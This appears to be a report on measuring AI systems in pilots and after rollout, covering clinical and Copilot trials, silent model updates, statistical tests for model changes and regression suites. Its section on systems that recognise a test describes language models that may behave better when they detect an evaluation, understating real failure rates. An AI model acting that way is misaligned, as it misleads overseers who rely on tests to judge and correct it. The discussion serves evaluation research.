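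Satisfaction can be a misleading measure of quality in medicine too. At Penda, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%) than patients who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suspect that patients judged their care by whether they got the medicines they felt they needed. If Penda had measured quality by how few patients went elsewhere, it would have rewarded inappropriate prescribing.

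Fewer errors in the records also don't guarantee healthier patients. Four days after that study ended, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues began a randomised trial of almost the same tool in all 16 clinics. They followed 9,347 patients for 14 days and reported the results in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The records were again better with the tool, and the odds that experts would find the treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group.

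After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The direction of the effect probably changed because the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One clinic, for example, supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the comparison group. A small benefit to patients remains possible, but a large one now looks unlikely.

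### Time saved with Copilot

Time savings are hard to measure because people usually have to guess how long a task would have taken without the tool. The UK Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* describes a trial that gave 20,000 government employees Copilot, a language-model assistant built into Word, Outlook and other Microsoft programs. Participants reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day (Werner, 2025, *UK Government Trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot Shows Promising Productivity Gains*).

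One of the participating departments, the Department for Business and Trade, published its own, more cautious evaluation, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). Staff kept a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The evaluators then corrected the results by counting all the time spent on a task as a loss if the person did not use Copilot's output or did the task only because they had Copilot. The table shows the average hours saved per task.

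| Task | As reported | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The correction may go too far for new tasks, since a picture that nobody would otherwise have made can still be useful. The diaries have other weaknesses. Only 32% of licence holders returned a usable diary, and 82% of those who did had volunteered for the pilot. However, volunteers were no more satisfied than staff the department had picked at random.

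The evaluators also watched 11 people do set tasks. Copilot users summarised reports in about 13 minutes, compared with 42 for people without it, and their summaries were more accurate. They made slides in 11 minutes instead of 18, but their slides scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 5 for the others. They were slower and less accurate at analysing data in Excel, although the diaries had reported one of the largest time savings for that task before the correction. With at most three people in each group, these results are little more than anecdotes, but they show how measuring only the time saved can miss a drop in quality.

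The department found no robust evidence that the time saved led to higher productivity, though it had collected little data on this. Its findings do not refute the 26-minute figure. The department warns against comparing its results with other departments' because their methods differed. People can also save time without producing more, and some interviewees used the time they saved for training or a lunchtime walk.

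In its own pilot, the council could pair each requirement in its specification with a test, and time a sample of tasks directly. It should also keep at least one measure that isn't used to tune the assistant or manage the staff. At Penda, a language model (GPT-4.1) that graded the same kind of records as the doctors found a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, while the doctors found 12.7%. Korom and colleagues suggest that the clinicians may have learned to write records that language models rate highly, because AI Consult had already been using one to check their records.

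### Novelty, learning and reliance

The Penda study had an induction month, in which clinicians got used to the tool, followed by a main period of seven weeks. The reduction in most kinds of error was larger in the main period.

| Kind of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the main period |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
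| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

If Penda had stopped after the first month, it would have had no clear evidence that the tool reduced diagnostic or treatment errors, because both confidence intervals included zero. The intervals for the two periods also overlap, so some of the apparent growth may be chance.

Staff habits did change, however. At first, clinicians with the tool left red warnings unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about the same rate as colleagues for whom the tool ran only in shadow mode. Penda then appointed enthusiastic clinicians to coach the others and showed each clinician how their rate compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other. The share of visits in which the first check came back red also fell, from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians learned from the warnings. But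 the clinicians who left the most warnings unresolved got worse again towards the end, so seven weeks may have been too short to show whether the new habits would last.

The later trial added no incentives for using the tool. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its red warnings and considered 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%. Agweyu and colleagues did not measure the rate of unresolved warnings as the earlier study had, so these figures do not prove that habits slipped, but they do suggest that an organisation should not count on the pilot's results if it plans to drop the pilot's coaching.

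Novelty can make early results look too good. At the Department for Business and Trade, daily use of Copilot peaked at 50% of licence holders on one day in the second week of October, but averaged 30% on working days over the three months. The share who used it at least once a week was much steadier, averaging 64% with a peak of 68%. Most people therefore kept using Copilot, but an evaluation based on the October peak would have overestimated how often they used it.

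Reliance takes longer to develop. When the department's pilot ended, some users found it hard to work without Copilot, and some said they did not check every output. An adviser who finds almost no mistakes for a month has an understandable reason to check less carefully. Suppose the council's assistant makes mistakes in 6% of drafts. If advisers catch 80% of these drafts, 1.2% of claimants get wrong advice. If advisers later catch only 40%, the figure triples to 3.6%, even though the assistant has not changed.

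The council could measure this by adding drafts with known mistakes to the advisers' queue in the first month and again in the sixth, with a safeguard to stop them reaching a claimant. It should also plot its results week by week. If they are still rising or falling when the pilot is due to end, the pilot's overall average is a poor forecast.

### Changes between pilot and rollout

Penda's tool changed considerably during the induction month. The team revised the prompts and warning thresholds after clinicians complained about requests for information that Penda did not normally collect. By watching clinicians at work, the team also found that replies had become slow because so many requests were arriving at once, a fault that earlier testing had missed. Engineers rewrote the code and got the average reply time below three seconds. Clinicians gave a thumbs-down to about 13% of the responses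 they rated in the first two weeks, and to 4–7% in later weeks.

A rule against changing the system during a pilot would waste such discoveries, but results from before the changes describe a version no longer in use. Korom and colleagues therefore based their main results on visits after the induction month. An organisation can similarly improve the system in a first phase, then record its configuration and leave it unchanged while collecting the results it will use to decide on the rollout. Even then, the rollout brings more users. Heavy traffic had already slowed Penda's tool once, and giving it to the other half of the clinicians could slow it again.

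Penda's earlier safety audit is more troubling. In 2024 its quality team reviewed 100 cases from the tool's first version, which gave feedback only when a clinician asked for it. The team could rate 99 of the outputs and found none unsafe. This gave Penda's leaders confidence to pilot the second version, which ran automatically in every visit and could interrupt the clinician. But the audit covered only the first version, and by the rule of three, finding no unsafe outputs in 99 cases is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

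In the later trial, experts judged 11 of the 1,000 red warnings they reviewed to be unsafe and inappropriate, and another 31 to be somewhat so. Red warnings are a special group of outputs, so these rates do not apply directly to the audit. Still, if 1.1% of the first version's outputs had been unsafe, an audit of 99 outputs would have had a 33% chance of finding no unsafe ones. Independent reviewers attributed no serious harm in the trial to the tool.

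Providers can change the model as well, sometimes without telling customers. Agweyu and colleagues identify the model in their trial as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but they began enrolling patients on 22 April. Either the clinics switched models during the trial or the date is a mistake. Readers would need to know which is true to judge whether the results apply to their own system.

### Systems that can recognise a test

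A language model might behave differently when it is being tested, as people often do when they know that someone is watching. It has learned from text that includes many tests, and test questions tend to be tidier or more contrived than real requests, so it may be able to tell the two apart. A fixed prediction model cannot change its behaviour in this way, because it applies the same formula to every case.

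In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked models which ones came from tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored an AUROC of 0.83 (0.5 is chance), compared with 0.92 for the human comparison group. That model is now old, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

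Recognising a test does no harm if the model then behaves as usual. If it behaves better, the test underestimates the failure rate:

measured failure rate = *r* × *f*(test) + (1 − *r*) × *f*(real)

Here *r* is the share of test cases that the model recognises, *f*(test) is its failure rate on those cases, and *f*(real) is its failure rate otherwise. Suppose a model fails in 5% of real cases but in only 0.5% of the cases it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the test cases, the measured failure rate will be 1.4%. Running more tests of the same kind will make that estimate more precise but will not bring it closer to 5%.

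This problem affects pilots less than benchmarks, because pilots use real cases. The risk returns when the council adds prepared questions to cover rare benefits. A good remedy is to build these tests from past conversations. Testers remove personal details, delete the system's last reply and have the new version write its own. The tests then include the typing errors, half-finished thoughts and odd digressions of real users.

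This method covers only situations that have already come up, and the earlier turns of each conversation contain the old version's replies. It is also harder to apply to a system that uses tools, because testers have to simulate the tools to avoid real consequences, and the model may detect the simulation. The council should therefore also compare failure rates in tests with those in a checked sample of live work. A gap would show that the test is a poor guide to live use, but it would not prove that the model detects tests, since the cases may differ in other ways.

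### The claim that 95% of company pilots fail

In August 2025 Fortune published an article headlined "95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing" (Estrada, *MIT report*, 2025). The figure came from *The GenAI Divide* (2025) by MIT NANDA, a project that grew out of the MIT Media Lab and develops technical standards for AI agents.

NANDA's researchers reported that 60% of organisations had evaluated AI tools built for specific tasks, 20% had piloted them and 5% had "successfully implemented" them. If all three percentages refer to the same organisations, a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. The 95% figure counts every organisation without a successful implementation as a failure, including those that never ran a pilot. For general chatbots such as ChatGPT, the researchers put the share of pilots that led to implementation at about 83%.

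The study also counted a tool as successful only if users or executives said it had caused a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A tool with a modest benefit would not qualify, so the failures cannot all be cases of "zero return", as NANDA's summary describes them. Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, made this point in a critique quoted in *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (Raynovich, 2025). 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, likewise called the headline a completely incorrect description of the findings.

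The data were also thin, coming mainly from interviews and surveys covering 52 organisations and a review of 300 public AI projects. MIT NANDA calls the adoption figures "directionally accurate" and acknowledges that organisations may have defined success differently. Raynovich objects that MIT NANDA had an interest in the result, because it recommends the kind of adaptive agents that its own standards support. He has an interest too, because his firm is building a competing database of company AI projects. He admits that this database is weighted towards successes.

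Even if the figure were accurate, it would be weak evidence of how AI systems behave. A company may drop a tool that works exactly as specified because it costs too much or does not fit the way people work, and another may keep a tool that makes frequent mistakes. A pilot that leads managers to reject a bad tool has served its purpose, but NANDA's method would count it as a failure. To find out how often good pilot results mislead, researchers would need to follow systems that did well in their pilots and repeat the same measurements after rollout. NANDA's figures instead record which tools companies adopted and whether people credited them with large gains.

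## Checking that the system in use is the one that was tested

If the council's assistant does worse after rollout than in its pilot, the council must first find out whether claimants are using the system the advisers piloted. The council rents the language model from a provider and sees only its replies. It also needs a rule for how much the system can change and still count as the same one.

### When two systems count as the same

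The strictest rule is that every part of the system in use must match the system that was tested, including the weights, system prompt, filters and hardware. An organisation can apply this rule to the parts it controls by recording each of them at approval, but not to parts it never sees.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares systems by their outputs. It defines two systems as the same if, for every prompt, both are equally likely to give any particular reply. Two systems can therefore reply differently to a prompt on one occasion and still count as the same. An outsider can test whether systems meet this definition.

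In *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026), the organisation that depends on a model writes a "production contract", a set of rules for the model's behaviour based on the organisation's needs, and tests each new version against it. A "compatibility gate" blocks any version that fails. But a contract covers only the behaviour its writers thought to include, so the improved model whose answers the council's form rejected could have passed.

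These rules can give different results when someone rewrites the system prompt. The weights stay the same, so a provider could truthfully say that the model has not changed, but the replies may change a great deal. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that even minor changes to a model's configuration, which includes its system prompt and sampling settings, could alter its outputs enough for a statistical test to detect the difference.

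It is harder to decide whether a compressed copy is still the model that was tested. Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, so that it needs less hardware. Going from 16 bits to four cuts the memory for the weights by three quarters, and a provider may regard the result as the same model at a lower cost. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the hosting company Together AI names the four-bit format in which it serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, while Groq, another host, does not disclose its format. Compression might reduce accuracy on difficult enquiries but not on simple ones, so a contract would have to require tests on both.

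New hardware matters less. Different chips may add numbers in a different order, which changes the scores and probabilities about as little as batching does. Claimants would almost certainly not notice. If a council insisted on identical hardware, it would have to approve its assistant again whenever the provider moved its requests to another kind of server.

Changing a content filter may leave most replies the same but change a few completely. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, applies a default content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not. Average scores might hardly differ between the two, but a claimant who mentions violence at home might get no answer from one of them. The council's contract would miss this unless it included such a question.

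The contract is the best guide to whether to keep using a system, because it concerns what users need. But running all its tests every day would be expensive. Checking the system's parts and outputs is cheaper, and can show an organisation when its earlier test results may no longer apply.

### Snapshots, aliases and silent updates

Software that uses a hosted model puts the model's name in each request. The name can be a snapshot, which refers to one fixed version, or an alias, whose underlying version can change. For example, a user's table in *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's customer forum, lists "gpt-4o" as an alias for the snapshot "gpt-4o-2024-08-06".

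An organisation that uses an alias gets new versions automatically, whether or not it has tested them. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" moved through ten documented releases in nineteen months, according to Abraham and Bucknall. A pilot at the start of that period would have tested a different model from the one that users got at the end.

The usual remedy is pinning, which means naming a snapshot in every request. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-5.6 Sol* says that snapshots keep performance and behaviour consistent, but the only snapshot it lists is "gpt-5.6-sol", which has no date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page follows the same pattern. OpenAI's list of model names includes dated versions of models up to GPT-5.5, but only undated names for the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models.

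A model name without a date can still refer to one fixed version. Anthropic dropped dates from its names with the Claude 4.6 generation, and its documentation says that each name still does this. OpenAI's undated names have been less stable. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that the company released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. Three days later, it fixed a bug that had made both worse at understanding images, but kept the same names. It advised customers who use images to run their evaluations again. OpenAI also describes "chat-latest" as a snapshot, although it points to the newest model in ChatGPT and the company updates it regularly. Customers should therefore look for a written promise that a version will not change rather than rely on the word "snapshot".

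Pinning also works only while the provider keeps the version running. OpenAI will shut down its August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 on 10 December 2026, according to a notice that a customer reproduced in another forum post, *Clarification needed*. The shutdown date can depend on the host. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it for another 143 days.

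A silent update is a change that affects a deployed system's behaviour but has not been publicly tied to a named version and a date. The image fix is a borderline case, because OpenAI announced and dated it but kept the same model names. A customer who recorded only the model's name could not tell which results came from the faulty version. Recording the date of every test and reply solves that problem, as long as the provider announces the change.

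### The Silent Updates Scorecard

To find out how much outsiders can learn about such changes, Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Their scorecard has 29 questions, such as whether a customer can pin a version that will not change without notice. They also scored seven hosting services, including Bedrock and Azure, on four further questions.

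The researchers finalized the questions before they began scoring. One rater then answered all of them using public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded a source, a date and a quotation for each score. A co-author checked whether this evidence justified the scores. When every provider scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for counterexamples.

| What an outsider can find | Providers (of nine) |
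|---|---|
| Model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 |
| Documentation of snapshots that customers can pin | 5 |
| Terms of service that permit outside benchmarking | 3 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases currently point to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
| A way to match an API reply to the evaluation of the system that produced it | 0 |
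| A content policy tied to a particular version | 0 |

Eight of the nine keep public changelogs, but these mostly cover launches and prices. Only three or four (Abraham and Bucknall give both figures) describe changes in how existing models behave.

Customers who use GPT-5 through the API, for example, cannot tell whether OpenAI's published safety results apply to the model they are using. In its 40-page account of the safety tests, OpenAI calls the models "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", but the API offers a snapshot called "gpt-5-2025-08-07". OpenAI does not specify in the account which snapshot produced the results.

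Anthropic came closest to linking its test results to the released model. It states that it evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, though some of its figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions. A customer who sees the right model name in a reply must still rely on the provider's word that the weights, system prompt and filters are the ones evaluated.

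Better identification is technically possible. The hosting service Replicate labels each deployment with a content hash, a code computed from its files that changes if any of them change. Abraham and Bucknall consider this the strongest method in their sample. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the files that the code identifies.

The answers to individual questions are more useful than the totals, which ranged from 8 points for Meta to 23 for OpenAI out of a possible 37. Some questions, such as how much notice customers get before a model is retired, are worth up to three points, while most disclosures are worth one. Cohere came second with 22 points, although its terms prohibit outside benchmarking. Another rater might have scored borderline cases differently, and nobody has measured how closely two raters would agree.

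The scorecard measures disclosure, so a low score is not evidence that a provider has made unannounced changes. A company could keep excellent internal records and publish none of them. The scores also go out of date quickly. Many of the cited documents are from May 2026 or earlier, before OpenAI introduced its undated GPT-5.6 names.

Many rules for AI require action after a "material" or "substantial" change but don't define how large a change must be to count. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead.

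| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift in benchmark scores, a significant change in what the model refuses, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the system again in full |
| Drift | Outputs on a large set of prompts move beyond a set limit | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokeniser (which splits text into tokens) | Log and disclose the change by a deadline |

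A provider that rewrote its system prompt or adjusted a filter would have to disclose it, however small the effect. Compression and new hardware are not on the component list, so a provider would have to disclose them only if they changed the outputs or capabilities enough. That threshold seems reasonable for hardware but more doubtful for compression, since Together AI already discloses its formats and other hosts could presumably do the same with little effort.

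The numerical limits in the proposal are only illustrations, and choosing real ones would be contentious. A provider could also keep its model's behavior the same on the prompts that regulators use while changing it on others. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the prompts or keeping some secret, but accept that this would only reduce the problem. They also want legal protection for researchers who benchmark in the public interest, because six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way.

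### Do two samples come from one distribution?

Without such disclosure, a customer has to look for changes in the outputs. Since a single changed reply proves nothing, the tester needs two samples, one from the system as it was at approval and one from the system now, and asks whether both could have come from the same distribution. The starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that nothing has changed:

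H₀: *P*(reply | prompt) = *Q*(reply | prompt) for every prompt in the test

Here *P* gives the probabilities of replies from the reference system and *Q* gives those from the system in use.

Suppose the council asks a model to choose blue or green, 50 times in January and 50 times in March. The model picks blue 35 times in January and 22 times in March, a difference of 26 percentage points. If nothing had changed, the month on each answer would be an arbitrary label. The council can therefore randomly split the 100 answers into two groups of 50 and measure the difference again. It repeats this thousands of times, and fewer than 2% of the splits produce a difference of at least 26 points. That percentage is the *p*-value, and the procedure is a permutation test. At the usual 5% threshold, the council would conclude that the model's behaviour has changed.

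Miao and colleagues use questions such as a request to pick a number or a colour to catch resellers that charge for one model and serve a cheaper one. They ask five questions 50 times each and compare the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from a trusted source. They calculate a *p*-value for each question with a chi-squared test, a standard formula for comparing counts, and combine the five *p*-values. For each of four current models they examined in detail, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time, and each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048.

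Partial swaps are harder to catch. If a reseller sends a share π of requests to the cheaper model, the customer sees a mixture:

observed probabilities = (1 − π) × genuine model + π × cheaper model

With π at one tenth, every difference is a tenth as large, and detecting it takes roughly a hundred times as many requests.

Frequent testing produces more false alarms. A test with a 5% threshold raises a false alarm in about 5% of runs when nothing has changed. Run hourly, it would raise about 438 a year. Continuous monitoring therefore needs a much stricter threshold, which reduces the test's power (its chance of detecting a real change).

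### Model Equality Testing

Colours are easy to count, but most applications produce longer text, and two long replies are rarely identical. Gao and colleagues therefore measure how alike the replies are:

1. Choose a set of prompts. In the main experiments, these were 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages, which the model had to continue.
2. Collect an average of ten continuations per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long, from the reference model and the same number from the API.
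3. Compare pairs of continuations of the same prompt by counting the positions at which both have the same token.
4. Calculate the distance between the two samples from the average number of matches:

   distance = matches within the reference sample + matches within the API sample − 2 × matches between the samples

5. Work out how often chance alone would produce a distance this large, either by drawing both samples from the reference model many times or by shuffling.

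If two continuations share 12 positions on average, whether they come from the same sample or different ones, the distance is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If continuations from the same sample still share 12 but those from different samples share only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. Statisticians call this measure the maximum mean discrepancy (the published version also rescales the counts).

In simulations, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4% against compressed models and models with a watermark, a statistical pattern that lets a provider recognise its own text. The test was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It was better at detecting fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. It usually detected a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the model had trained on computer code and the test used Wikipedia text.

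Testers compare a service's outputs with a reference sample, and the source of that sample determines what the result means. If a model's weights are public, a tester can run a genuine copy to produce the sample. Gao and colleagues did this in the summer of 2024 for four of Meta's Llama models and found that 11 of 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) gave outputs that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. Together AI passed every test. Liang, a co-author of the study, co-founded Together AI but says he did not share the work with any of the providers before publication. Customers of a closed model such as GPT-6 have no genuine copy to run, so they can only compare the service with its own earlier outputs. They can learn whether it has changed since then, but not whether it was the advertised model to begin with.

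A tester who has a copy of the model can learn more from each reply. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks one reply from the API among many replies from the copy. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely. *DiFR* (2025) uses the same random seed for both systems, which removes most of the variation from sampling, but this works only if the provider lets the tester know or set the seed.

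### Tracking log-probabilities

Each generated word is one random draw, so a tester who sees only the words has to estimate the model's probabilities from repeated samples. Some APIs also return the log-probabilities of the most likely words, which are the logarithms of the model's probabilities at temperature 1, so the tester can read those probabilities directly. The values still vary between identical requests, because of batching and because requests may go to different chips, so the tester cannot simply check whether they are equal.

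Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, deal with this by averaging:

1. Send the one-letter prompt "x", ask for a single token, and record the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens (usually between 5 and 20 of them). Repeat this *N* times in each period.
2. Calculate the average log-probability of each token in each period. If a token is missing from one reply's list, use the lowest value on that list, since the true value cannot be higher.
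3. Calculate the mean absolute distance between the two sets of averages:

   *S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |āᵢ(before) − āᵢ(after)|

   where *n* is the number of different tokens and āᵢ is the average for token *i*.
4. Pool the replies from both periods, shuffle them into two new groups and recalculate *S*. The *p*-value is the share of shuffles in which *S* is at least as large as the original.

Suppose only two tokens appear. Their averages are −0.50 and −1.20 in January and −0.56 and −1.10 in March, so *S* = (0.06 + 0.10)/2 = 0.08. If shuffled groups typically give about 0.01, the change is larger than random variation would usually produce.

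The reply to "x" can reveal a change made for an unrelated purpose because fine-tuning and compression usually alter weights throughout the model, which tends to shift its probabilities on every prompt at least slightly. Longer prompts worked only about 1% better.

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to compare methods. They made 58 altered versions of each of five open models, 290 in all. They fine-tuned some versions on one to 512 conversations, removed some weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. Each method then had to distinguish comparisons of a model with an altered version from comparisons of the model with itself. The table gives each method's AUROC on this task, where 0.5 is chance. Chauvin and colleagues shorten AUROC to AUC.

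| Method | AUC | Smallest share of weights removed that it detected reliably | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities after "x" | 0.915 | 1 in 1,024 or less | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 1 in 16 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 1 in 2 | $146 |

Much of the log-probability method's advantage is its lower cost. Its confidence interval (0.864 to 0.958) overlaps with that of the algebra questions (0.802 to 0.944), so the benchmark does not clearly establish which is better overall at detecting changes. The low score for Model Equality Testing doesn't contradict its earlier results, because most of TinyChange's alterations are subtler than those Gao and colleagues used.

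The yearly costs are based on sending each prompt once an hour at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices. Each test in the benchmark used ten samples from before a change and ten from after, so at that rate the tester would need ten hours to collect the new samples. Most organisations could afford to send the prompts more often.

The method's main weakness is that few providers return the log-probabilities it needs. When Chauvin and colleagues tried the endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, only 23% of those that responded returned log-probabilities, though that was enough to monitor 189 live endpoints. GPT-6 Astra does not return them, according to OpenAI. A provider could also recognise the prompt "x" and keep answering it with the old model, though it would risk its reputation if caught.

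### Detecting changes without log-probabilities

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) present a cheap method that uses only the text of the replies. It relies on prompts for which two words are almost exactly tied as the model's first choice, which they call border inputs. From the formula for sampling, the ratio of the two words' probabilities is:

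*p*₁/*p*₂ = exp((*z*₁ − *z*₂)/*T*)

If the two words' scores are equal, each word appears half the time at any temperature. If a small update then raises one score by 0.01, that word's share rises only from 50% to 50.25% at *T* = 1. At *T* = 0.001, the odds in its favor become exp(10), or about 22,000 to 1, and the other word almost never appears. With an ordinary prompt, where one word is well ahead, the same update would have no visible effect at low temperature because the leading word would be chosen every time.

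Exact ties should be extremely rare, but computers round numbers and batching shifts the scores, so near-ties behave like ties in practice. To find these border inputs, the researchers sent many very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and kept those that produced more than one answer. They found at least one on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how thoroughly they searched.

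They then send each chosen prompt 50 times to record a baseline. Later checks use five of these prompts, three times each, and compare the answers with the baseline. One prompt would be too few, because three responses from an even split between two answers all agree a quarter of the time. If the prompts behave independently, the chance of this happening on all five is about 0.1%.

On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, also at temperature zero, reached 0.88 for $67. One alarm on a live service was clearly explained by Together AI's changelog, which showed that the company had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one.

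Border inputs work only if the tester can set the temperature close to zero, which OpenAI does not allow for GPT-6 Astra. The method also fails if a model reasons before it answers and the provider hides the reasoning, because the tester cannot see the first token. For such a model, a customer can still compare ordinary replies at the default settings, but this costs more.

### Whether a change is harmful, and what caused it

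A clear statistical difference can be harmless. Gao and colleagues compared the statistical distance between pairs of Llama services with the difference in their accuracy on programming problems. Distance accounted for only about 39% of the variation in that difference (*R*² = 0.392). Some pairs were far apart even though both services failed almost every problem, because they failed in different ways. More sensitive tests will more often detect changes that no user would notice.

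A monitor that reports no change can also be misleading. Someone who sent GPT-6 Sol the letter "x" every hour in September would have learned nothing about the image bug, because the prompt contained no image. A new filter for medical questions would not change the reply to "x", and neither would many changes that only shorten long answers. The most sensitive tests can therefore detect a harmless hardware change but miss a filter that leaves some claimants without an answer.

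The routing step in the council's own assistant might treat "x" as a greeting or a mistake and reply without using the main model. The council can monitor the model by sending "x" directly to the provider's API, but it should also send a fixed set of real enquiries through the whole assistant. It could compare those replies using the method of Gao and colleagues, though each check would cost more.

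The customer cannot tell from the outputs what caused a change, because new weights, a longer system prompt, compression and different chips can all move the same probabilities. If a reseller has swapped one model for another, Miao and colleagues can identify the most likely substitute, but only among candidates whose answers they have already collected. For other changes, the customer can check the changelog or ask the provider, though asking may not help. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes; two declined to give details and two did not reply. The customer can still find out whether the change did any harm by running quality tests on the new version and comparing the results with the baseline.

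## Testing whether performance has got worse

Software engineers compare the quality of versions by running a regression suite, a fixed set of test cases, on each one. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running the suite automatically whenever the model, the prompts or the retrieval ranking changes, and after any major update to the documents. The council would therefore run its suite when the provider retires a snapshot and when April's leaflets arrive.

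### Building a regression suite

Each test case consists of an input and a way to tell whether the output is acceptable. The council starts with the specification and, for each requirement, writes at least one enquiry that the assistant would get wrong if it broke that requirement. Whenever an adviser finds a serious mistake, the council adds the enquiry to the test suite so that the same mistake can't return unnoticed. The council should also add a random sample of real enquiries, with personal details removed, and score that sample separately. A suite full of old failures is harder than ordinary work, so its pass rate doesn't estimate how often claimants get wrong advice.

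Even an identical version would appear to have got worse if the test kept only the cases that the current version gets right. Those are the cases a new version could get worse at, but some of the passes were luck. A model that answers a question correctly half the time may pass when the cases are selected and fail on the next run.

A test case can also be faulty. Fullscript's *Benchmarking the agents that write our code* describes a suite in which every coding task has a part shown to the model and a hidden answer key. Before adding a task to the suite, the engineers check that its hidden test fails on the unrepaired code. The council could similarly run a case with the relevant leaflet temporarily removed from the assistant's store. If the answer still passes, the case can't detect a missing leaflet.

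Fixed test cases make versions comparable, but they become less reliable over time. Published questions and answers can end up in a model's training data. OpenAI helped make SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, a standard test after August 2024, but its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the set increasingly contaminated and recommends a newer one. A private suite is less likely to leak, but staff can still overfit to it by adjusting the system prompt until those particular cases pass.

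The council could therefore add fresh enquiries every few months and run both the old and new versions on them. Both are needed because the fresh enquiries may be easier or harder than the previous batch. If the new version does better than the old one on the fixed cases but not on the fresh ones, overfitting is a likely explanation.

### Scoring by rule, by people or by a model

Software can check by rule whether a reply states £160, links to the right page or follows the required format. Chishti and Oyinloye found several failures of this kind in a small manual trial of Claude models. For example, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the task required Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. One function also passed every test with Sonnet 4 but failed a test the next day, which they took as a sign of a silent infrastructure change. Ordinary variation could explain this equally well,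 and ten runs on each day would have been better evidence.

Rules work badly for free text. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) points out that exact-match tests don't work when many wordings are correct, and that it is hard to decide how similar an answer must be to count as a match. Rules can also be too lenient. For *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the independent evaluator METR asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 code changes written by AI. The maintainers would have rejected many that had passed the automated tests.

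People can judge whether advice is clear and complete, but they are slow and often disagree. The council should give them written criteria, hide which version produced each answer, and have two advisers score some of the same answers to see how far their scores differ.

The cheap alternative is a model judge, a language model that scores another system's answers. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) puts the cost of a strong judge at about $0.0016 per answer, so scoring 1,000 would cost less than $2. The council should first compare the judge's scores with its own advisers' scores on a sample of answers, especially for the mistakes that matter most.

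### When the judge changes

A hosted judge can change too. If an update by its provider makes it stricter, the assistant's scores will fall even though the assistant hasn't changed. Pinning the judge to a snapshot helps while that snapshot remains available. The council can also save the assistant's old answers and have the current judge score them together with the new ones, so that the same standard applies to both.

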